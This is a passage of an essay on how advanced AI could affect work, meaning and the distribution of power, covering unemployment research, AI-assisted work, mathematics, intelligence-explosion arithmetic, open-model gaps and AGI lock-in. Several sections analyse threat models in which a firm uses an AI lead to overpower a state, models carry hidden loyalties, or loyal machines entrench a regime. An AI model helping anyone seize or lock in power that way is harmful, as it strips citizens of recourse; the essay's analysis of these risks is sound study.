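The textile factory in Marienthal, a village near Vienna, closed during the Great Depression and left most families without work. Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel went there with a team to see what people did with unlimited free time, and published the results in 1933. Loans from the workers' library had fallen by almost half in two years, even though it had stopped charging fees. The team timed people in the main street with a hidden stopwatch and found that men walked more slowly than women and stopped more often. Many men no longer carried a watch and could hardly say what they had done between breakfast and lunch. Women still had households to run and kept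 to a timetable.

This is the classic evidence that people need the structure of a job. But the families were also very poor, and some had no benefits left. Hunger and a lack of prospects could have caused much of the lethargy.

Ninety years later, the regional employment service ran an experiment there that gave unemployed people work. From October 2020 to March 2024, it guaranteed a job to everyone in the municipality who had been unemployed for at least nine months. Most participants worked for a social enterprise on projects for the municipality. Kasy and Lehner matched the first 62 participants in pairs by age, sex, education and similar traits, and chose at random which member of each pair would start four months earlier. In February 2021, while the second group was still waiting, they surveyed both groups about the benefits on Jahoda's list. The scores below run from 0 to 100, and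 higher is better.

| | Still waiting | In the programme |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom from financial strain | 44.2 | 64.1 |
| Social recognition | 61.5 | 75.3 |
| Activity | 55.5 | 66.7 |
| Social interaction | 56.9 | 65.4 |
| Collective purpose | 55.3 | 61.6 |
| Time structure | 67.0 | 72.1 |

General well-being rose from 58 to 73 on a similar scale, while depression and anxiety did not change measurably. Only about 20 people in each group answered, so the differences in the last three rows could be due to chance. The programme also raised average income from 888 to 1,280 euros a month, and less financial strain accounts for nearly a third of the total improvement in the table. The trial did not test how participants would have felt with the extra 392 euros but no job.

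Collective purpose rose slightly in these jobs, which the employment service had created to suit the participants. A government that wanted to keep people busy after AGI would have to create such jobs for almost everyone. People in them might gain recognition and a reason to get up, but they would know that a machine could do the work.

Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues (2022) tested the effects of work and money separately in Rohingya refugee camps in Bangladesh. They gave some of their 745 participants a weekly payment and offered others simple survey work for about the same amount. The work improved people's mental well-being, but the money alone did not. Two thirds of the workers were willing to continue without pay. This is good evidence that work can matter apart from pay. However, the refugees had very little else to do, and people with a free choice of hobbies might value the same job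 much less.

### Why unemployed people may be a poor guide

Unemployment usually makes people unhappy. Paul and Moser (2009), in *Unemployment impairs mental health*, combined the results of 237 studies that compared people at one time and 87 that followed them over time. On average, 34% of unemployed people had psychological problems, against 16% of employed people. A typical unemployed person was more distressed than about 70% of people with jobs (an overall difference of 0.51 standard deviations). Unhappy people are also more likely to lose their jobs, but Paul and Moser found this effect weak and concluded that unemployment causes distress.

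The effect may be smaller than that. Sterud, Lunde and colleagues (2025), in *Mental health effects of unemployment and re-employment*, used 38 studies, all of which followed people over time, and found a difference of 0.19 standard deviations, which would make the typical unemployed person more distressed than about 58% of workers. Symptoms eased when people found work again. Sterud and colleagues rated all this evidence as low-certainty.

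Either way, an unemployed person today has troubles that would disappear if nobody had to work, such as job rejections, worries about the rent, and having to explain to others why he has no job. Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb (2014) isolated the last of these by following Germans who went straight from long unemployment into retirement. Their days hardly changed, since they had no job before or after, but they became markedly more satisfied with their lives. People who retired from a job showed little change. A large part of the misery seems to have come from failing to do what others expected.

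Company would also be easier to find. Cristobal Young and Chaeyoon Lim (2014) showed that unemployed Americans feel better at weekends, and that the improvement is almost as large as it is for workers. Unemployed people are free all week, but at weekends their friends are free too.

The evidence is mixed on whether people would mind being out of work less if everyone were in the same position. *Psychological and physical well-being during unemployment* (2005), which combined 104 studies, linked distress to how central work was to a person's life, so people who grew up without expecting a career might suffer less. The economist Andrew Clark found in British data that unemployment hurt men less where more of the people around them were also out of work. But the 2005 review found that neither the general unemployment rate nor the level of benefits made a difference, although Paul and Moser found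 more distress in countries with weak protection for the unemployed. In Marienthal, where most families were out of work, people still borrowed far fewer books than before.

A more hopeful case is the ultra-Orthodox community in Israel, where nearly half of working-age men have no paid job, many of them because they study religious texts full time. They are poor but report being very satisfied with their lives. Their community gives them three of the four things without employers, since they have a strict timetable, constant company and high standing. This shows that people can do without jobs. But these men also have the fourth thing, being needed, because they believe that God requires their study and that it protects their people, so their case doesn't show that people can do without that too.

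Evidence from people without work today could also make the future look better than it would be. Unemployed people can hope to find work again, and retired people can look back on forty years of it. A twenty-year-old who had never been useful to a stranger, and never expected to be, would have neither comfort. Nobody has studied such people, because there have been so few.

### People who suddenly have more money

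Lottery winners get money without losing their jobs. David Cesarini and colleagues (2017) compared Swedish players who had won different amounts by chance, and found that winning reduced yearly earnings by about 1.1% of the prize, or about 1,100 euros a year for a prize of 100,000 euros. Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and Cesarini (2020) surveyed players 5 to 22 years after the draw. Those who had won large prizes were more satisfied with their lives, and the effect had not faded, but the effects on day-to-day happiness and mental health were much smaller.

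Contrary to popular stories about lotteries, idleness didn't ruin these winners, but most of them kept working, and people still needed them.

OpenResearch, a nonprofit that Sam Altman helped to fund, ran one of the largest cash trials in the United States. It gave 1,000 people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois 1,000 dollars a month for three years, and gave 2,000 others 50 dollars a month for comparison. Eva Vivalt and colleagues reported in 2024 that those who got the larger sum worked one to two hours less a week and spent most of that time on leisure. Their stress fell and their mental health improved in the first year, but both effects had disappeared by the second. The payments were too small to live on and recipients knew when they would end, so they had good reason to keep their jobs.

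Extra money helps people a little, though the benefit lasts in Sweden and is brief in America. People who receive it keep working nearly as much, perhaps because they value their jobs or because the sums are too small for them to stop.

### What working with AI does to motivation

AI can also take over the interesting part of a task long before it replaces the worker. *AI can immediately boost worker productivity* (Braun, 2025) describes four experiments by Suqing Wu and colleagues with 3,500 people, who wrote texts such as emails and performance reviews. Some used ChatGPT for the first task but not the second, while others did both without it. When those who had used ChatGPT then worked without it, they reported 11% less intrinsic motivation, meaning the wish to do something for its own sake, and 20% more boredom.

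Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested something similar with fractions. People solved about a dozen problems with or without GPT-5, and then everyone got three more to do without it. In the first experiment, people who had used the AI skipped 20% of the final problems, against 11% for those who hadn't. But the researchers had removed more of the weaker people from the unaided group, because the AI's help made weaker people harder to spot in the other group. They fixed this in a second experiment with 585 people, and the rates were then 10% and 7%, a difference that could be due to chance. People who had mostly asked the AI for answers skipped 13%, while those who had asked for hints skipped 5%, but people chose how to use the AI, so these groups may have differed in other ways.

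Creative work may be more vulnerable. *Made in the Image of the Creator?* (Carson, Hanel and Van Tilburg, 2026) reports three experiments with 651 people in Britain and the United States. Participants felt less authentic and less motivated, and more guilty, ashamed and disgusted, about creative work they had done with AI than about work they had done alone. They also thought the AI-assisted work contained less of their love, which statistically explained part of the gap in authenticity.

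Just believing that AI has done the creative part of a task can make the task feel slightly less meaningful. Brookings' *When people think AI did the creative work* describes an experiment in which 3,628 Americans and Dutch people rated three slogans for a campaign to drink more water. Those told that AI had written the slogans found the task less meaningful by 0.07 standard deviations and were 3.4 percentage points less likely to offer a slogan of their own. Overall, about 26% of participants offered one.

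Other researchers found that people enjoyed AI's help. Participants in *Neural and Cognitive Impacts of AI* (2025) had more fun writing a poem with Microsoft's Copilot, but not a personal reflection. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) let some undergraduates use AI to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay on it. These students enjoyed learning more than the others did, and they did better in a later test without AI. A week later, only those who had used AI as a tutor, rather than letting it write for them, had kept their gains.

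Much of the disagreement disappears if what matters is who leads the work. Hosanagar and Ahn (2026), in *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, had 285 students write one story alone and then another with ChatGPT, under one of three sets of rules. One group could only approve or reject ChatGPT's ideas, much like the official in the benefits office who signs 900 rulings a day. These students were less satisfied than those who planned the story themselves or worked on it with ChatGPT throughout, and they saved no extra time.

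All these experiments lasted minutes or hours, and few people would do most of the tasks for pleasure. The results give a fair idea of how office work might feel in the next few years, but hobbies are a better guide to what people would do with their lives if they could choose freely.

### Chess and decompilation

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and a free program on a phone can now beat any human player. Chess is still more popular than ever. Chess.com, the largest site, passed 100 million registered members in December 2022. Many of them joined because of the pandemic and a Netflix series rather than because of machines, but the machines' superiority clearly didn't prevent the boom. Any beginner can also now use a chess program for free coaching.

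Volunteers who decompile video games had a very different experience. They reconstruct readable source code from a finished game so that people can repair it, modify it or run it on new machines. A game of moderate size used to take a group of volunteers years. According to Rétrologie's *decomp.dev, qui suit les décompilations, ferme son index*, the site decomp.dev began in 2024 to track all these projects, with progress bars to motivate contributors.

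In October 2026 its administrator, who uses the name Encounter, announced that it would close. *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (Koebler, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra had made the work easy, and Encounter could no longer tell which projects were mainly human. Outsiders also copied half-finished projects, had AI complete them and released barely working versions before the volunteers could finish. Watching a percentage rise had been fun when each fraction took real effort, but had become "a hollow numbers game".

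Chess survived as a hobby while volunteer game decompilation broke down, because chess players were never needed. Nobody was waiting for the result of a club game, so a machine that plays better takes nothing away from it, and players can always start another. Once a game has been decompiled, though, nobody needs to do it again. Volunteers wanted to solve the puzzle, but they also wanted to give other fans something those fans couldn't get elsewhere, and AI took away the second reason.

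Chess rules also forbid computer help during a game, and organisers ban cheats, so a rating still measures the player's own skill. The decompilers had no such rule, and it would have been hard to enforce, because you can't tell from finished code whether a person wrote it. They could try to create one, much as speedrunners, who compete to finish video games as fast as possible, keep separate records for runs made with software tools. But a human-only decompilation would still be a slow way of making something that already existed.

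Neither case is this simple. Lee Sedol, one of the greatest players of the board game Go, lost to Google DeepMind's AlphaGo in 2016 and retired three years later, saying that AI was "an entity that cannot be defeated". For someone who aimed to be the best at Go, and not just the best human, a machine did spoil the game. Fans who only wanted to play an old game on a new computer are better off. And decomp.dev is closing only its public index, so people who enjoy the puzzle can carry on privately.

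### Mathematicians after the autumn of 2026

Mathematics is a bit like both hobbies, but it is also a profession. After OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof in September, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he didn't expect ever again to prove a theorem "because I'm actually needed to prove it". Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) quotes him and describes a talk at Berkeley two days after the announcement. Ken Ono, who had left academia for an AI company, told about 150 students and staff that the profession they were training for might not exist. They responded angrily.

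In November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, notes that no human has read the 17 million lines of computer-checked proof. A version for human readers would exceed 250,000 pages. Since almost everyone already believed the hypothesis, she thinks the proof's main value is the new connections it probably contains between branches of mathematics, but nobody knows where in the proof they are.

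Whether mathematicians have lost their purpose depends on what they were trying to do. In April, before the largest of these results, Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, quoted the mathematician Bill Thurston's view that the point of mathematics is to produce understanding, not just theorems. In *On proof and progress in mathematics in the age of generative LLMs*, Ng (2026), a doctoral student in Bonn who opposes the use of these models, wants to redefine a mathematician as someone who seeks human understanding, and to change how people earn credit accordingly. On this view, mathematics could survive as chess did, because a machine can't understand a proof for someone else.

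Zibrowius (2026), in *Disgusted by AI?*, calls such talk of community and beauty a "feel-good fairy-tale". He argues that mathematicians have always given their greatest rewards to whoever proved a theorem first, and far less to those who explained it well. If he is right, mathematicians are closer to the decompilers, since a theorem needs proving only once and machines now often prove it first.

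Both accounts can be true of the same person, who enjoys understanding a proof and also wants to be the first to find one. A secure income would solve part of the Berkeley students' problem, because they could study mathematics without needing a university to hire them. But nobody would need them to solve open problems. People might still need them to explain the machines' proofs, until the machines became better at that too.

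## Which assumptions about speed, access and permanence carry the arguments?

Much of the danger described so far depends on how fast AI improves. Mathematicians, for example, may have twenty years or only one to get used to machines that explain proofs better than they do. Some of the danger also depends on who can use the best systems and whether people could later undo the harm. Several of the arguments hold even if the alarming assumptions about speed, access and permanence are false.

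### How an intelligence explosion would work

Cotra's scenario, in which a company a few months ahead overpowers its own government, depends on AI improving extremely fast. Bentham's Bulldog's claim that people might have only days to settle questions that would normally take years depends on this too. A president could replace soldiers with obedient drones, or a firm could replace its accountants one by one, without such rapid improvement.

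The usual reason to expect rapid AI progress is I. J. Good's idea of an intelligence explosion, in which AI does the research that produces better AI. But research gets harder as the easy ideas run out, so progress speeds up only if AI gets better at research faster than the problems get harder.

Suppose a developer takes 12 months to make its software twice as good, and software that is twice as good does research twice as fast. If each doubling takes 1.5 times as much research as the last, the second takes 9 months and the third less than 7. If each takes 2.5 times as much, the second takes 15 months and the third almost 19, so progress would slow down even though AI was doing all the research.

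Limited computing power also slows AI research. Researchers test their ideas by training AI models, and a cleverer researcher with the same computers can't run many more tests. In a simple mathematical model where thinking and experiments matter equally, doubling the thinking without adding experiments makes research only about 1.4 times as fast (the square root of two).

| Research needed, compared with the previous doubling | Effect of software twice as good on research speed | Time for ten doublings (a thousandfold improvement) |
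|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 2 times | under 4 years |
| 1.5 times | 1.4 times (no extra computers) | about 13 years |
| 2.5 times | 2 times | about 33 years |

These inputs are invented, but they show why informed people can disagree so widely. A modest change in either of the first two columns turns an explosion into a slowdown. The table leaves out two things that would weaken the second brake. Companies keep buying computers, and better software can reduce the computing power each experiment needs.

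### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

The best evidence on speed comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Staff from METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on models, computing power and staffing. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

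The public part of that estimate uses an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current speed-up. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain it. But much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and the link to messier work is uncertain.

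Outsiders can't check the conclusion properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR saw no obstacle that would stop research from accelerating further, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of possible obstacles. He adds that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

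Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that to double the pace of progress, AI must be speeding up the researchers themselves by much more, perhaps tenfold. (She works at METR but had no part in the assessment.) Models improve because of better algorithms and more computing power for training. If each used to supply half of the progress, and computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the total. If researchers' work and experiments also matter equally to better algorithms, researchers have to work nine times as fast (three squared). Since ideas are also getting harder to find, Cotra arrives at about ten, close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff informally report.

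Cotra's reasoning also shows that speeding up researchers speeds up progress much less. On the same assumptions, researchers would have to work 49 times as fast to quadruple the old pace of progress, and 361 times as fast to increase it tenfold, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. A company with millions of AI researchers might reach such numbers, and she writes that simply extrapolating a compounding speed-up would give superintelligence within a year. But we would also expect a tenfold speed-up of researchers to only double progress if experiments were a serious bottleneck.

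Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI at least doubling the pace of progress. Cotra thought METR's findings meant Anthropic had already crossed it. In a companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the early-warning threshold. On 10 November Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for accelerated progress, because of what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

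### Choosing experiments and finding data

AI could reduce how much the need for experiments slows progress by choosing experiments well. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this skill on eight research tasks, such as selecting training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. The AI system under test decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while a fixed coding model did the programming. The researchers also recruited 24 human experts, at least two per task, who worked with the same coding model. Everyone had 40 hours on one powerful chip.

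Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempt on each task, which is roughly like taking 17 hours to reach a result that took the expert 40. The size of this advantage is very uncertain, with a confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The best models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with about every 14 months before that.

The models became much quicker at reaching a good result, but the quality of their final results improved at a steady rate, doubling relative to the experts' results every 14.6 months. Jaffe and Sherburn also chose tasks that were easy to check and gave quick feedback, whereas large training runs do not give quick feedback. When they put their trend into an existing forecasting model, its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. This result depends on the trend continuing and applying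 to research at the leading companies.

Data could be a third brake. AI learns fastest where a computer can score its attempts, and diplomacy is much harder to score than a proof. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who wrote about capital with Trammell, argues in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that this matters less for AI research than for most work. He says AI companies care mainly about whether a method improves their models, which they can measure, and don't need a beautiful theory of why it works. An AI system that tried thousands of combinations of known ideas would therefore be more useful to them than to mathematicians, who also want to understand why a result is true.

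Cindy Wu objected on X that most of the difficulty lies in defining what to measure so that AI can't game it. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, answers that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen or how quickly it masters a new video game. He also describes a comparison of training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026, which found that better data explained more of the progress than better designs. The data improved mainly because researchers filtered it better and generated more of it artificially, and AI could do both.

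Patel's answer is persuasive for text, mathematics and code, but less so for work whose results take years to appear. A system can practise a million proofs in a week, but it would have to wait years to find out whether a school reform helped pupils find jobs. Patel says that GPT-6 can solve famous mathematical problems but can't edit his videos, and he expects AI research to close such gaps later. An intelligence explosion could therefore start in a few subjects, then spread quickly or slowly to the rest of the economy.

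### Forecasts from next year to 2050

Patel expects AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly as early as next year. According to Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano sees a one in three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government will exist within a year if nobody slows down. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

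A panel of outside experts expected a longer wait. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked them when AI would beat the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming that it happens this century. Their median answer was 2050, according to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). Superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events, said 2047.

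These forecasts differ partly because they describe different events. "Every occupation" is a very demanding standard, since a single occupation that is hard to automate would delay it, and full automation may include physical work such as plumbing. The panel also answered before the Navier–Stokes proof and METR's report. Its dates are probably too late for the mental work that matters most to a coup or to AI research, though someone who expects the last few occupations to take much longer could still defend 2050.

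If progress is slow, the arguments about a sudden lead become much weaker. A change spread over thirty years would give voters in a country with four-year terms at least seven chances to elect a government that would tax capital, regulate military AI and retrain officials, while a three-year change might give them none. But gradual disempowerment doesn't require fast progress, and slow progress might make it harder to notice. Labour's share of income could also fall without fast progress, because it depends on how completely machines can replace workers.

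### Three months at ten times the pace

A lead is how far the best AI developer is ahead of the next, in months. How much the lead is worth depends on how fast the leader is improving:

advantage in months of ordinary progress = months ahead × pace of progress

At the ordinary pace, a company three months ahead of its rival has made three months' more progress. If AI doubles the pace, the same lead amounts to six months of progress at the ordinary pace, and if AI makes it ten times faster, the lead amounts to thirty. The rival may speed up just as much three months later and stay only three months behind, but by then the leader has already made those thirty months of progress.

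A thirty-month lead in AI could matter enormously in designing weapons or breaking into computers. The thirty months before GPT-6 Astra's release began in March 2024. Patel recalls that models that year could barely solve any problems in a high-school mathematics competition, and by September 2026 an OpenAI model had solved one of the most famous problems in mathematics.

The burst might not last three months. If the leader ran at ten times the ordinary pace for one month and then hit a bottleneck, its lead would be worth 12 months instead of 30. Its rival could also steal the new methods or hire the people who knew them. And ten times the ordinary pace is far beyond anything METR measured. Anyone who expects a company to overpower a state therefore has to assume that the pace is very fast, that it lasts long enough, and that the company's methods stay secret.

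Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are only months behind the best commercial ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long they took to match scores that closed models had reached earlier. On 3 December, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the gap at about 4.4 months in September. In cybersecurity, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, put it at six to seven months.

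At today's pace, the gap between the best closed models and open models wouldn't let anyone rule the world. Mozilla estimates that the length of task the best closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so a lag of 4.4 months means that closed models can do tasks about 1.7 times as long as open models can. If progress were ten times faster, the same lag would equal 44 months of progress at today's pace, or eight doublings. When an open model could do a job that takes a person 8 hours, the best closed model could do one that takes about 2,000 hours, or roughly a year of full-time work.

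The published gaps also compare open models with the models companies sell. Companies use stronger models internally, such as the one that found the Navier–Stokes proof, so the real gap is wider. It would widen further if a company stopped selling its best systems, and the published figures wouldn't show it.

### Why cheap AI may not spread power

The price of a given level of AI ability is falling so quickly that a village school can now afford help that a ministry would have struggled to buy a few years ago. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

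But falling prices help the rich as well. If a town spends a million euros a year on AI and a company spends ten billion, a 13-fold fall in price gives each of them 13 times as much AI, and the company still has 10,000 times as much as the town. This gap doesn't affect how well the town can plan its bus routes, but it matters a great deal if the two are in conflict, for example if the company finds flaws in the town's software faster than the town can fix them.

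The most advanced systems are also becoming more expensive to build. In *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, Dwarkesh Patel (2026) and the chip industry analyst Dylan Patel expect Anthropic and OpenAI to control most of the world's usable computing power within a few years, because the two companies earn more from it than anyone else and can outbid other buyers. Both Patels also expect total investment in AI to pass 10 trillion dollars by the end of the decade, and they could not settle whether anything would counter the trend towards centralisation. Boaz Barak (2026), in *All Watched Over*, compares today's AI to the mainframes of the 1960s, which only large organisations could afford. Small, cheap machines later spread computing beyond those organisations, but AI has so far improved by using ever larger data centres.

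A billion people could use AI every day while a handful of companies controlled it. Suppose a hospital gets its diagnostic AI through a website. The supplier can raise the price, change the model overnight or withdraw it, and it can see what the doctors ask. A hospital that downloads an open model avoids all of that, but it still needs chips to run the model and has to wait for someone else to publish the next version. None of the 16 notable open releases that Mozilla examined came with a full account of how its training data was put together, so the hospital couldn't rebuild the model or easily learn what its makers had put into it, which could include a hidden loyalty, as it could in the supplier's model.

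### Who else gets the weapon

Barak argues that nobody should have a monopoly on intelligence, including a careful laboratory or a well-behaved AI system. He works on AI safety and accepts that the dangers are real. But he points out that Soviet spies were also real when Senator McCarthy hunted for them in the 1950s, and that Americans later decided the loss of freedom had not been worth it.

Spreading AI widely makes it harder for anyone to dominate, but it also gives more people the means to attack. If one person in a million wanted to release a dangerous virus, a country of 80 million would have 80 such people, and whether they all had a capable AI assistant would matter more than how many honest people had one. Giving honest people more AI would help only if defending were about as easy as attacking. That may be true of software, where the owner can fix a flaw permanently, but it is less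 likely with biological viruses, because a vaccine has to reach millions of people.

A delay before equally capable open models appear can be useful. If open models are six months behind in cybersecurity, software companies have six months to find and fix flaws with the best closed models before any criminal can download something equally good. But the companies that have those closed models also go unmatched for six months. Both effects would be larger if AI progressed ten times faster.

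Dickens (2026), in *On Democratizing ASI to Preserve Civil Liberties*, sketches a way to share AI without ever giving one group a decisive advantage. Everyone would get a capable assistant. Developers would then make each new version only slightly better, so that it couldn't defeat all the older ones combined, and give it to everyone before improving it again. A company that kept a new version for itself would lose a conflict with the rest of the world.

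The plan depends on small steps, and an intelligence explosion would make it very hard to keep to them. Dickens gives the plan perhaps a 1 to 10% chance of preventing a developer from keeping the best AI for itself, and doubts that it would help against attackers. The plan would need an international agreement with chip monitoring, and he thinks countries that could agree on that should pause development instead. He also worries that many superintelligent systems with different goals might threaten or fight one another.

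Sharing information can also speed up the race between AI developers. Anthropic said it redacted METR's evidence to remove information that could help other developers move faster. That is reasonable for a company worried about racing, but it stops the public from checking one of the most important claims about AI. Giving the full evidence to a few courts, legislatures and safety agencies would allow some outside checking without making the methods public.

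If nobody gets far ahead in AI, a company can't easily overpower a government, and secret AI advisers are much less useful to someone plotting to seize power. But a president could still buy obedient drones, and employers could still replace their staff with AI.

### Would loyal machines make an order permanent?

Past dictatorships have ended partly because they relied on people. Officials retire, soldiers change sides, and children reject their parents' beliefs. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008, about two thirds of them in coups. Other dictators have died in office and left the country to someone with different ideas.

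Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that AGI could remove most of these causes of change. A loyal machine doesn't have to age, defect or retire, and its owner can copy its goals exactly. Several copies would protect those goals from damage. If three copies each have an independent 1% chance of corruption, the chance that two or more are corrupted is about 0.03%, so two intact copies could nearly always correct a corrupted third. Stored copies could also check whether the machines in charge were still pursuing the original goals.

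*AGI and Lock-in* concludes that if most of the world's economic and military powers set up an AGI-run institution to pursue fixed goals and gave it the means to defend itself, it could last for millions of years. The paper argues that this is possible but doesn't predict that it will happen. The conclusion also assumes that developers can give AGI the goals they intend. Copying the goals would preserve any mistake in them, and if all the copies had the same flaw, a majority vote wouldn't reveal it.

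Rivalry is a serious obstacle to lock-in, because an order that can't change may lose to one that can. The Tokugawa shoguns ruled Japan from 1603 and kept out most foreigners for over two centuries. American warships arrived in 1853 and forced the country to open its ports, and the shogunate fell within fifteen years. A locked-in state with AGI might avoid this by freezing its politics while still improving its weapons. It might also have no rivals left, or agree with them to leave each other's political systems alone. So rivalry makes lock-in unlikely while several powers are competing freely, but it offers little protection after one of them has won.

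Succession might be harder to solve than it looks, because a ruler has to decide whom the machines should obey after his death. In 1969 the Spanish dictator Francisco Franco chose Juan Carlos as his successor and had him swear loyalty to the regime's principles. Franco died in 1975, and with the new king's support Spain held free elections in 1977. Machines loyal to Franco might have held the king to his oath, but Franco's parliament had voted for the reform that led to the elections, using a procedure his laws allowed. The machines would have had to choose between Franco's rules and what he would have wanted, and he could have prevented that conflict only by foreseeing it.

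A ruler could tell his machines to act on their best interpretation of his wishes, or to refuse every constitutional change. He could also try to live much longer with the help of AI-driven medicine. None of these options is foolproof. The machines may interpret his wishes in surprising ways, and a ban on change leaves a government unable to deal with whatever its founder overlooked. But a government that works badly can still last if nobody is able to remove it.

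A regime also doesn't have to last millions of years to be permanent for the people living under it. A Russian born in the month of the October Revolution was 74 when the Soviet Union dissolved. For most practical purposes, the question is whether machines could make a regime last a few generations longer than it otherwise would, and that seems much more likely than a million years of stability. If machines replaced the officers who might stage a coup, that would remove the most common way for dictators to fall.

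The claim that people without capital could never recover their position also depends on permanence, because otherwise a later government could tax or share out the wealth. If people can undo such outcomes, a coup or a mistaken handover would still be terrible, but more like the dictatorships that countries have escaped before. Treating rule by a few as comparable to extinction would then be much harder to justify.

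| Assumption | Arguments that need it | Arguments that work without it |
|---|---|---|
| AI improves very fast | A company turns a short lead into power over a state; a handover is urgent | Governments neglect people they don't need; workers lose their share of income; decisions drift to machines |
| Only a few people have the best AI | A company overpowers a government; plotters use secret AI advisers | A president uses obedient drones; cheap machines replace workers; work loses its meaning |
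| People can't undo the outcome | A permanent underclass; rule by a few that is as bad as extinction | A coup or a loss of income harms people living now |

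## How do the expected benefits weigh against these dangers?

Whether the risk is worth taking depends on how good the benefits are and whether people could have them without the dangers. Few people would risk permanent rule by a handful of others for better office software, but many would accept some risk for a cure for cancer.

### Cures, growth and government

The best-known forecast of the benefits is Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). It describes the five to ten years after the arrival of AI that amounts to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Amodei thought such AI could exist as early as 2026.

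He was most confident about biology. He estimated that more than half of its progress comes from about one major discovery a year, often a new tool such as the gene-editing method CRISPR. A small number of talented people make these discoveries, often years later than they could have. He therefore guessed that AI could make them at least ten times as often, which would fit 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10. He expected this to prevent or treat nearly all infectious diseases, cut cancer deaths by 95% or more, prevent Alzheimer's and perhaps double the human lifespan to 150. He doubted that AI could fit a century of progress into a single year, because cells take days to grow and trials on people often take years.

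He was less sure about poverty. He guessed that about half of the health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years. His "dream scenario" was for developing economies to grow by 20% a year, which he said would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's current income in 5 to 10 years. At that rate, his starting figure of $2,000 a person would grow to about $5,000 in five years and $12,400 in ten. China's income is around $13,000 a person, so catching up would take the full ten years even in this scenario.

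In the essay, Amodei was much less hopeful about government. He saw no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy or peace. He hoped democracies would take the lead in AI and share the benefits with countries that supported them. He thought AI might also make courts less biased and help all citizens get the public services they are entitled to, but admitted these ideas were vague and perhaps utopian. His confident forecasts are about health and don't rebut the arguments about power.

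It is too early to test most of these predictions. In 2024, Amodei imagined the medical advances arriving between 2031 and 2036. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) still believed that AI could cure most major diseases in 5 to 10 years, which gives the same dates. Mathematics has advanced at roughly the speed he described, but proofs don't require cell cultures or patients, so this is weak evidence of how fast medicine will advance. Rentosertib, a drug for a deadly lung disease, still has to go through trials even though the company Insilico Medicine used AI to choose its target and design it. In a trial published in 2025, patients on the highest dose gained lung capacity over 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost some. But the trial had only 71 patients, and larger ones take years.

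### Expert help for people who can't afford experts

Some people expect AI to spread power by giving ordinary people expert help that only the rich could previously afford. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and co-founder of OpenAI, made this case in *Power to the people* (2025). He argued that computers and satellite navigation reached governments and large organisations before individuals, whereas chatbots reached the public almost at once, and a billionaire couldn't buy a much better one than a student had. He also thought individuals had more to gain than companies, because most people are experts in one thing at most, while a company already employs lawyers and programmers.

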